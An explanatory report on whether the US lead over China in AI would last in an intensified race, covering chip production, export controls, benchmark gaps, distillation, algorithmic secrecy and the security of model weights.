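# Would the US Lead in AI Chips Survive a Race with China? Chip Production, Algorithmic Secrecy and Security

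## What the US lead in AI consists of

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, and the American ones have mostly been ahead. The US lead is much larger in computing power than in model quality. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and publishes on AI, estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China. Yet the best Chinese models match the best American ones after about half a year. How long the hardware advantage would last in an intensified race, and how much of it would turn into better models, depends on chip factories, export rules, and how easily techniques and finished models leak between the two countries.

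### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the leading versions of Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. Building one takes compute, algorithms, data and skilled people. Compute means the processing capacity that companies use to train and run models, or the amount of calculation they do with it. Because chips differ greatly in processing power, analysts count them in a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the on-paper processing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, and a B300-equivalent is that of one B300, a later and much faster chip.

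Developers first pre-train a model to predict text, much of it from the public internet, then post-train it by rewarding it for solving problems, writing working code and following instructions. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7% over the same period. This shift affects how the two countries compare on data. Neither has much of an edge in raw text, because Chinese and American laboratories pre-train on largely the same internet, but post-training needs specialised tasks and worked examples, and the Chinese industry that supplies them is at a much earlier stage than the American one. On talent, Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin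 AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. A company that learns to train an equally good model with a third of the compute has, in effect, three times as many chips. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The value of a hardware lead therefore depends partly on which techniques each rival knows. If two rivals know the same techniques, the ratio of their effective compute is the ratio of their chips. If the rival with a sixteenth of the chips had algorithms 16 times as efficient, the two would be level.

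Owning chips, knowing a technique and holding a model's weights are different kinds of possession. Chips are physical goods that someone has to manufacture, ship, house and power. A technique can spread through a published paper or an employee who changes jobs, but it is of little use to a company without the chips to apply it. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds them can run the model without having trained it, but cannot learn from the weights alone how to build the next one. Some companies, including most Chinese laboratories, publish their weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the strongest Chinese model of late 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights that anyone can download. At one byte per weight, that is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive, but holding the model in memory while it runs would take 35 H100s.

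A developer can also benefit from a rival's model without possessing it, for example through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. Distillation is a form of fast following, which means staying close behind a leader by using what the leader has already shown to work, through papers, hired staff, copied outputs or theft. The research organisation RAND grades the protection of model weights against theft in five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. Level 5, or military-grade security, would have to hold against the most capable states.

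### The chip supply chain

Nvidia, a US company, designs most AI chips but owns no factories to make them. A foundry manufactures the chips, and for nearly all leading AI chips that foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. Foundries improve in generations called process nodes. A newer node packs transistors more densely, so a chip can do more calculation with the same area and electricity. To print the finest patterns, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to project the circuit onto a silicon wafer. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes these machines.

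The processor also needs fast memory, because running a model means repeatedly moving its weights from memory into the processor. If the memory is slow, a fast processor sits idle much of the time. Leading AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed directly beside the processor. SK Hynix in South Korea is the main supplier, followed by Samsung, also Korean, and the American company Micron. In the last step, called advanced packaging, TSMC joins the processor and memory into one unit.

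The American lead in chips is shared with allies. The most valuable designs are in the United States, but much of the manufacturing is in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. China has its own designer, Huawei, and its own foundry, SMIC, but they work without ASML's best machines, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest part in Chinese production. 80,000 Hours estimates that America produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. The ratio for capacity in use is 16 to one, because Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips.

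The US government has used its allies' hold on this chain to slow China down. ASML has been unable to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the licence. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. It tightened the limits a year later because Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips to comply with the old limits. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. The US loosened its policy in January 2026 by approving sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's stronger chips, though Beijing told its AI companies to hold off. For years the rules also let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The Commerce Department tightened the rules on renting in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's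 *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual measure of the lead is the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Researchers estimate this gap with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed on this scale by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14.

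The top score on this scale has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch AI's count, so a gap in points converts roughly into a gap in time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scores 154.0, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scores 145.3. The 8.7-point difference equals about seven and a half months. This estimate is imprecise, since the confidence interval for Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, a range equal to nearly a year of progress.

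Estimates from 2026 fall in much the same range. 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months, and Tom's Hardware reports an Epoch comparison that put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. In April the US standards agency NIST placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Inc. Russia. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, spoke of six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Some of these figures probably rest on the same index, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI also reports a lag of only four months since January 2026, but that figure compares open-weight models (those with published weights) with closed ones, regardless of country. The average gap in that comparison was 8 points, which would be nearly seven months at 14 points a year, so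 the method of converting scores into time can matter as much as the scores.

The size of the lead depends heavily on which tasks are tested, as results from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, show. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the company's Intelligence Index and ranked fourth in the world, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page. That was above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*) and 3 points behind the leader. On October 27, the company replaced about half of the tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro then scored 46, while the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. The gap widened again in November because of a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, which took first place with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page. Tom's Hardware gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 47.

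One likely reason for the fall from 3 points behind to 12 is secrecy. In the new version 60% of the index comes from tests with private questions or withheld answers, and developers cannot easily train for those. Training for public tests is ordinary practice. Many companies buy training data for exactly the benchmarks on which they are behind, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* observes, and American laboratories are no exception. But Artificial Analysis changed the subjects as well as the secrecy, and Kimi's deficit is largest on scientific work and expert questions. It scored 34% on a set of research tasks on which GPT-6 Astra managed 63%. On a benchmark of coding and other work in a computer terminal, it came first of all models with 67%. A developer can make use of this unevenness. In its own announcement of the earlier Kimi K3, Moonshot published 35 benchmark results, and K3 beat Claude Fable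 5 on 12 of them and Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Scores also depend on how much compute the tester uses. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the new index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, where each task costs ten times as much. It led the index in October, but at low effort it falls well below the best Chinese model. A ranking at maximum effort partly measures how much compute a company can supply, which favours the side with more chips.

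In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 that covered only hacking. One test gave the model 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's engine for running web code and asked it to build working attacks. K3 scored 32%, above the 24% of the best earlier open-weight model. It never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, which the strongest models achieved on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Another test simulated a break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

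The assessment calls K3 "significantly below" the newest models but gives no figure in months in its text. The widely repeated six-month figure comes from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who said in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman, 2026) that K3 was "closer to six months behind" in cyber skills. K3's overall cyber rating rests on the Chrome test alone, and the network had no defenders. Just before the K3 results came out, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported that the UK institute had also found that the hacking gap between open-weight and closed models shrank during 2026.

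The smallest commonly cited figure for the US lead is 2.7%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) took it from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". Arena turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. In March 2026 the best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. The percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without any change in the votes. By the usual chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That is a real finding about everyday questions, which most good models now answer acceptably, but it is little help in judging how the models compare on a day-long programming task. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that companies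 can raise their Arena ratings by testing several variants in private and by training on the site's data.

In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported a similar figure, putting Chinese models just 3% behind on LiveBench, another collection of tests, down from 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). The Chinese model was DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, but an October version of it scored 32 on the new Artificial Analysis index, 26 points behind the leader. Small differences in score can hide large differences in ability when the best models all score near the top of a test. The best-supported estimate of the US lead in general capability is six to eight months, though it could be somewhat longer after the American releases of November.

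All of this concerns models that the public can use. The leading American companies no longer release their most advanced models, as Froman notes in the same interview, and the models that matter most for a company's own research are the ones it uses internally. The internal lead equals the public lead plus however much longer American companies hold their models back than Chinese companies do. If American companies waited five months before release and Chinese companies two, a public lead of seven months would mean an internal lead of ten. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual delays. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible" that China had very good private models too.

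### Hardware, capability and deployment

People use "the lead" to mean an advantage in installed hardware, in the capability of the best model or in the ability to serve AI to very many users, and each can change without the others. The hardware lead is 16 to one. The capability lead is about half a year on benchmarks, and it can vanish faster than the hardware lead because a thief who copied an American company's weights would have that model the same day.

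The thief would still need chips to run it for more than a handful of users. Anyone can legally get Kimi K3's weights for free, but the model runs only on advanced chips, almost all of which are American designs. McGuire told Froman that Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens (word fragments) for K3, more than some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models cost. According to 80,000 Hours, ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, fewer than half as many as ChatGPT has in a week, and China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

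How widely a country's AI is used depends on more than chips. Chinese open-weight models are popular around the world, including in the United States, and a model that trails by half a year is good enough for many jobs. China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which people often cite as a reason it will win. Qian thinks this matters little at present because China is short of advanced chips and memory, though cheap power does help it run less efficient chips.

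## Three views of whether the lead would last

In an intensified race, both governments would treat AI as a national priority, spend more on it and spy on each other more. People disagree about whether the American lead would survive this. Some expect it to last because the United States has more chips. Others think China could cancel that advantage by stealing a few techniques, so secrecy matters more than hardware. A mixed group of academics, China specialists and chip executives expects any lead to be short or doubts that export controls can preserve it.

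### Compute decides

Many readers of *AI 2027*, a forecast in which China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028, thought it underrated China. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast, replied in *Why America Wins* (2025), attributing the American advantage to compute.

The group estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15% and all other countries 10%. It expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027, even if China kept smuggling chips as successfully as before and made more of its own. In 2025 Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies, and paying about 60% more for compute because of export controls. They were therefore getting about 16% as much compute for their money, slightly below the 20% implied by the two countries' 2024 shares. The more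 recent estimate from 80,000 Hours, 16 to one, is much more favourable to the United States than the five to one implied by those shares.

But no single project has all of a country's chips, and a model's quality depends on how much compute one project can gather. By the group's count, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. The AI Futures Project assumed that China would start merging its companies' chips in 2026 and soon have 10% of the world's compute, out of its total of 15%, in one national project. American compute would stay split among companies, but the largest company's share would grow to 15 to 20% of the world total. The leading American project would then have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one.

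The group considers these assumptions generous to China because they suppose that the US government enforces its chip controls as poorly as before, and that China centralises almost all of its compute within about two years while the United States centralises hardly any. If the United States pooled two thirds of its chips, as China does in this calculation, the ratio between the two projects would return to five to one.

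Better algorithms could in principle make up for fewer chips. The AI Futures Project doubts that China could get far enough ahead in algorithms to do this, because AI developers constantly pick up one another's techniques. Much of this happens without spies, through published papers, hired staff and use of rivals' models. The group expects both countries to tighten security, but very strict rules would slow research, and many researchers would quit if they had to work on a military base without their phones. Some leakage would therefore continue through 2027 and 2028, and with both sides using similar algorithms, the side with more chips would have more effective compute.

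The group also thinks the United States is probably ahead in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model caused alarm in early 2025 because of its reported training budget of $6 million, but later analysis put the real cost closer to $1.6 billion. DeepSeek had also bought many chips just before the controls took effect.

The group thinks a larger pool of Chinese researchers would not change the result much either, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. In its model of automated research, AI systems multiply the number of researchers by 1,000, each as good as the best humans, but progress speeds up by a factor of only 25. The two- to fourfold advantage in talent that China might one day have looks small by comparison. The group also notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff.

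The group expected the decisive period to be 2027 and 2028, with an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems do AI research and build better successors at an increasing pace. By then China would not be making enough good chips, and the United States could still find enough electricity. If the US kept enforcing its controls poorly, China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement, extended to equipment and components, could delay this until the late 2030s. The group agreed that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion did not come until the 2030s.

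Enforcement therefore makes a very large difference for its cost. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, had a budget of $200 million, and the AI Futures Project thought a few hundred million dollars more would be enough. Without the extra enforcement, it expected a slight American lead in 2027 that would shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With it, the United States could have a strong lead in 2027 that lasts to 2035 or beyond.

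A year later, in May 2026, the American developer Anthropic published a policy paper on the question. *2028* claims that with strict enforcement, the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and has long supported export controls.

Anthropic argues that talent, data and clever algorithms are of no use to a laboratory without enough compute. China cannot make enough itself, since Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, figures that the Council on Foreign Relations also gives. Anthropic also argues that a lead in compute would grow into a lead in algorithms, whereas the AI Futures Project treats algorithms as roughly level. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. As models take over more of the research, a laboratory with a better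 model and more chips to run it on will improve faster still.

Chinese models trail American ones by only months, which is puzzling if compute matters this much. Anthropic attributes the small gap to two workarounds. Chinese laboratories smuggle in American chips that they are barred from buying, or use such chips in data centres abroad. They also distil American models, training their own on outputs collected through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If the US government closed both routes, the gap between the models would widen until it reflected the gap in hardware. Anthropic cites a study that estimates the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if restrictions were stronger.

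The paper describes two versions of 2028, the year by which Anthropic expects AI to be transforming economies and militaries. In the version that is better for the United States, policymakers have closed the loopholes, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, with the lead still growing. Chinese companies sell little AI outside a few autocracies, and Washington can negotiate with Beijing on AI safety from a position of strength.

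In the other version, the US government has left the loopholes open or loosened its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for slightly weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres across the poorer parts of the world and fill them with older chips. China can spare these chips because its own companies use American ones bought under licence, smuggled in or rented abroad.

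Anthropic warns that the word "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line after which one country has won for good. But it thinks decisions made in 2026 will largely determine which of the two versions comes about.

### Secrecy decides

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that algorithmic secrets were more important than the chips the US government was guarding. In his essays *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that American laboratories were about to discover the techniques for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. He expected that within a few years these techniques would matter more than having a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger.

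Aschenbrenner estimated that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, each year. A laboratory whose techniques are two years ahead therefore has the equivalent of ten times as many chips, and one that is four years ahead has the equivalent of 100 times as many. He expected American laboratories to be years ahead of Chinese ones if they kept their discoveries secret. The export controls raised Chinese computing costs perhaps threefold, which is equivalent to about one year of algorithmic progress.

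He also thought that the next discoveries would be of a different kind. Developers had improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more internet text, and they were running out of good text. They were trying to get past this "data wall" with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and with synthetic data, which models produce themselves. A country that did not know how to do this could not overcome the shortage of text by adding chips.

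Aschenbrenner did not expect AI techniques to keep spreading as quickly as they always had. They had spread because companies published them, and until about 2022 anyone could read the basic recipe for a large language model. The leading laboratories had since stopped publishing, and academic researchers contributed little at the frontier. He expected the gaps between companies and between countries to widen, provided that the new techniques stayed secret.

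On Aschenbrenner's account, the laboratories have to protect their techniques years before they have to protect their weights. Stolen GPT-4 weights would soon have been out of date, but a technique from 2024 might be used in every later training run, including the one that produces AGI. Weights become more valuable to steal than techniques only as AGI gets close. A state that stole a model capable of doing AI research could then run many copies of it and begin its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind. Protecting weights at that level would require new hardware and differently designed data centres, so Aschenbrenner wanted that work to begin at once too.

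In June 2024, he forecast that American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs for AGI to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026.

His evidence was the state of security at the time. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks and few internal barriers. Google DeepMind placed itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 would give it some chance against the most capable states. US prosecutors had charged a Google employee with taking AI code for the benefit of companies in China. The employee had pasted the code into the Notes app on his laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account, and Google did not notice at the time.

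Aschenbrenner nevertheless believed that the laboratories could keep their secrets. Some trading firms keep their methods secret for years, although an employee could explain them in an hour. Perhaps a few dozen people at a laboratory need to know exactly how a breakthrough works, and the company could vet and monitor them closely. This would deal with ordinary industrial espionage. Protecting against an all-out effort by the Chinese state would require data centres cut off from outside networks, guards as on a military base, security clearances, and research in rooms built for classified work. He thought that only the government could provide these. He accepted that they would slow research, but thought a country would be better off keeping its whole advantage at 90% of its pace than working at full speed and losing everything to theft.

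Aschenbrenner's model was the atomic bomb project. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for use in a reactor. German physicists measured the absorption incorrectly, had no published result to check against and turned to heavy water instead. According to Aschenbrenner, this mistake doomed the German bomb project.

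He thought that China might well outbuild the United States and would find a 100-gigawatt cluster much easier to construct, so he did not rely on American hardware to make up for leaks. He also cared about the size of the lead for safety reasons, because a country one or two years ahead could slow down when its systems became dangerous, while a country one or two months ahead would have to rush.

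Others have since used this case to propose military-grade security. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve within months. Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of government secrecy, thinks that no private company can defend itself alone against a determined state. He therefore rejects a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to rely mainly on requiring laboratories to disclose their safety tests and plans.

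Arnold draws on an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. The report described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and how hackers could work out the architecture of a small AI model from the electricity its hardware uses. It also warned that Chinese-made components could contain back doors.

Arnold proposes rules that become stricter as models become more dangerous. Most AI would stay unregulated. For models of intermediate risk, the government would require safety tests and enforce secrecy around weights and new algorithms. The most dangerous models would need government-audited data centres and government-cleared staff. A new classification system would make both these models and the methods for building them state secrets. Whether a model belongs in this group would depend on abilities such as making its own decisions and planning strategically.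 Arnold does not think a full Manhattan Project is necessary, and he wants the government to share the cost.

### The lead is short-lived or cannot be held

People who doubt that the lead can last have different reasons, and some of them support parts of current US policy. One reason is that AI spreads quickly whatever governments do. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, makes this case in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues against dropping AI regulation to win a race. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment against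 China's $9.3 billion. Abiri concludes that an advantage in resources does not produce a durable advantage in capability.

Abiri sees several causes. Computing costs fall so fast that a follower can soon match last year's best models for a fraction of the price. The cost of running a model of a given quality dropped 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Companies also give away much of their work, and about two thirds of the large general-purpose models of 2023 were open source. Secrets also get out, as when a hacker stole internal details of OpenAI's technology in 2023. Finally, researchers change jobs, and in 2022 almost half of the top AI researchers had done their undergraduate degrees in China. Abiri notes that a confidentiality agreement may protect a particular document but cannot stop researchers from using their experience and general understanding at their next employer.

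Export controls may help China in the long run by forcing it to make what it used to buy. In congressional testimony, Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but might speed up Chinese chip development in the medium and long term. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades, but made it a national priority only after the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC and introduced the controls on chips and chipmaking machines. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up 41% of it. Chinese laboratories that used to depend on Nvidia now work with Huawei and other domestic chipmakers to improve hardware and software together, without American technology. Chan would keep the controls but use them selectively, and would focus mainly on improving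 American AI.

Abiri cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had held back innovation at the firms they affected. Those firms spent more on research and filed more patents.

Huawei and DeepSeek, for example, have reason to work together because Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove what its chips can do, and DeepSeek cannot buy as much compute as it needs. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, forecast that DeepSeek will rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to deliver some as early as the last quarter of 2026.

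Electricity could also favour China if the race goes on for long enough. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates that by 2030 China will have enough spare power for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice the capacity it projects for the United States. Much of that power would come from coal plants, most of which now run well under half the time. Huawei's main system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing power, so the 280 gigawatts would be equivalent to about 110. That would still be enough to match all the computing power in the United States in 2030. However, China would lack the chips to use this electricity, so its power supply would help little in a race that ends in 2027 but a great deal in one that continues into the 2030s.

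Goujon and colleagues also doubt that having the best model decides the race. The Chinese government aims to have AI devices, agents and applications in 70% of the economy by 2027, and most of these do not need the best models. China also assembles most of the world's electronic devices and is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, so it could retaliate against tighter chip controls by withholding materials that American industry needs. Chan likewise told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to put AI into factories, hospitals and robots more than they want to build AGI.

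Scarcity has also pushed Chinese developers to get more out of each chip. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only a small part of the model for each word, so a very large model needs no more calculation than a much smaller one. DeepSeek reduced the computation needed for long texts with sparse attention, which processes selected earlier passages instead of all of them. Moonshot and Alibaba store weights in as little as four bits each, a quarter of the usual 16, which saves memory and speeds up the models. American companies work on the same techniques, but Chan thinks they are more central to Chinese research because Chinese companies have less choice.

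Some statistical evidence supports this. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese research shifted towards compute-saving methods after the controls of October 2022. They also counted how often programmers copied open language-model projects to build on them. Around major US policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects with Chinese links and by 0.012 for those with American links. These are correlations, and Chinese interest in open models was also growing for other reasons.

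Chinese developers have made the efficiency argument themselves. In July 2026, notes leaked from a DeepSeek investor meeting, including remarks "widely attributed" to Liang (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). Neither he nor the company had confirmed the remarks when Zhang reported on the minutes in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. According to the minutes, DeepSeek is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies but has achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power, and it hopes to narrow the gap to between three and six months. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives the lag as six to 18 months for Chinese AI as a whole.

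In an unofficial translation published by The Low Down, Liang says Chinese companies may have a lasting cost advantage because American companies have never needed to economise and so have not learned how. According to Zhang's account of the minutes, Liang considers Huawei's newest system comparable to Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 in performance and price, and thinks the remaining software problems will mostly be solved within a year. Huawei still has difficulty making enough of these systems.

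Liang's remarks also support the case for compute. He attributes every difference between the two countries, whether in models, talent or applications, to computing power. He says the largest American models use about 800 billion weights for each word, roughly ten times as many as the most advanced Chinese ones. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if all of the $7.4 billion it had just raised went to compute.

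Other Chinese executives disagree with one another. Tang Jie of Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, said that the gap with American models "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Caixin's *Huawei's Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025) reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, expects the world to have too much computing power soon and thinks that practical uses of AI matter more than theoretical breakthroughs.

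Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, argues that the United States should sell chips to China. His company would profit from this. Huang told an interviewer that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Fortune (2025).

Huang starts from the estimate that about half of the world's AI researchers are in China, and he argues that they will write software for whatever chips they can get. Most AI developers now use CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and a program written for CUDA has to be adapted before it can run on a Huawei chip. If Chinese developers have to build on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huang expects them to create a complete alternative that China can export, whereas if they can build on Nvidia's, he expects the popular Chinese open models to run best on American hardware. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia* (2026) quotes him as saying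 the competition is about "which stack the world runs on", where the stack is the combination of chips, software and models.

He also thinks withholding the chips achieves little. In May 2025 he called the export controls "a failure" because they had given Chinese companies the motivation and government support to develop faster, Quartz reported. A year later he said that China had all the chips it needed and that Huawei was thriving in Nvidia's absence and exporting to other countries, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. If he is right, selling to China would add little to Chinese capabilities and would keep Chinese programmers on an American platform.

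### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about dates. The AI Futures Project is thinking of 2027, while those who stress Chinese energy and chipmaking are thinking mostly of the 2030s, so they could both be right. They differ on how soon AI will do most AI research, and whether China can produce enough chips before then. An interruption to chip production in Taiwan would also remove the supply on which the American advantage depends.

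The three views also differ on leaks. The AI Futures Project and Abiri both think that techniques will keep spreading, but the AI Futures Project concludes that chips will decide the outcome, while Abiri concludes that no lead will last. Aschenbrenner thinks that a serious effort could stop the leaks. The effect of a theft can be calculated from the two sets of figures. With 15 to 20% of the world's compute against a pooled Chinese 10%, the American leader has 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as China. If its techniques are also one year ahead, its effective compute is roughly five to six times China's. A theft of those techniques would bring the ratio back to between 1.5 and 2.

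The 10% figure is in doubt because no one knows whether China would pool its chips, as the AI Futures Project assumed it would. Liang complained that far too many Chinese companies were building foundation models and spreading their resources thin, while only three companies in the United States were building them, according to The Low Down's translation.

It is also unclear how many months a shortage of chips would delay progress. In the AI Futures Project's own model, more talent can speed up research somewhat. If each doubling of talent sped up research by the same proportion, a 25-fold speedup from a thousandfold increase in talent would imply that a fourfold increase nearly doubles the pace. That is as much as the American leader's entire advantage in chips over a pooled Chinese project.

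Anthropic and Chan disagree about why Chinese models are now so close to American ones. If the main reasons are smuggled or rented chips and copied outputs (distillation), the US government could widen the gap by cutting these off. Chan accepts that distillation is a serious problem but says it cannot fully explain the progress of Chinese laboratories, whose published research contains real innovations. An American crackdown would achieve less if more of that progress comes from the laboratories' own engineering.

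The effect of export controls on Chinese chipmaking is hard to establish, because nobody can observe what China would have done without them. Anthropic points out that Beijing began its large chip programmes years before the controls. It also cites an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. If he is right, Huang's plan would give China more compute without slowing Huawei. Huang's claim that China already has the chips it needs is also hard to reconcile with Liang's statement that computing power is the biggest gap.

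For those who put secrecy first, the lead also depends on whether security improves in time. Even if the laboratories kept their techniques secret, the theft of one model able to do AI research could end the lead. The laboratories would need protection against the most capable states before such a model exists, and both Aschenbrenner and Arnold expect that protection to take years to build.

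## How fast China can make its own AI chips

Epoch AI estimated in a September 2026 study of Huawei's plans that the company will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that its chips' performance will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce, so its output is a good guide to what China could make if it lost all access to foreign chips.

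Epoch AI estimates how much memory, the scarcest part, Huawei can get from each source and calculates how many chips that memory would supply. It then multiplies the number of chips by the performance of each, measured in H100-equivalents. By this measure, the Ascend 950, Huawei's main new chip of 2026, equals half an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

The study expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million chips in 2026:

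| Chip | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory other than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Together, Huawei's chips equal about 880,000 H100s. The 910C is an older design but more powerful, equal to about three quarters of an H100, so chips with foreign memory supply around two fifths of Huawei's computing power this year. Nvidia will ship about 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. It makes four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is roughly seven times as powerful. Even at the edge of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6%.

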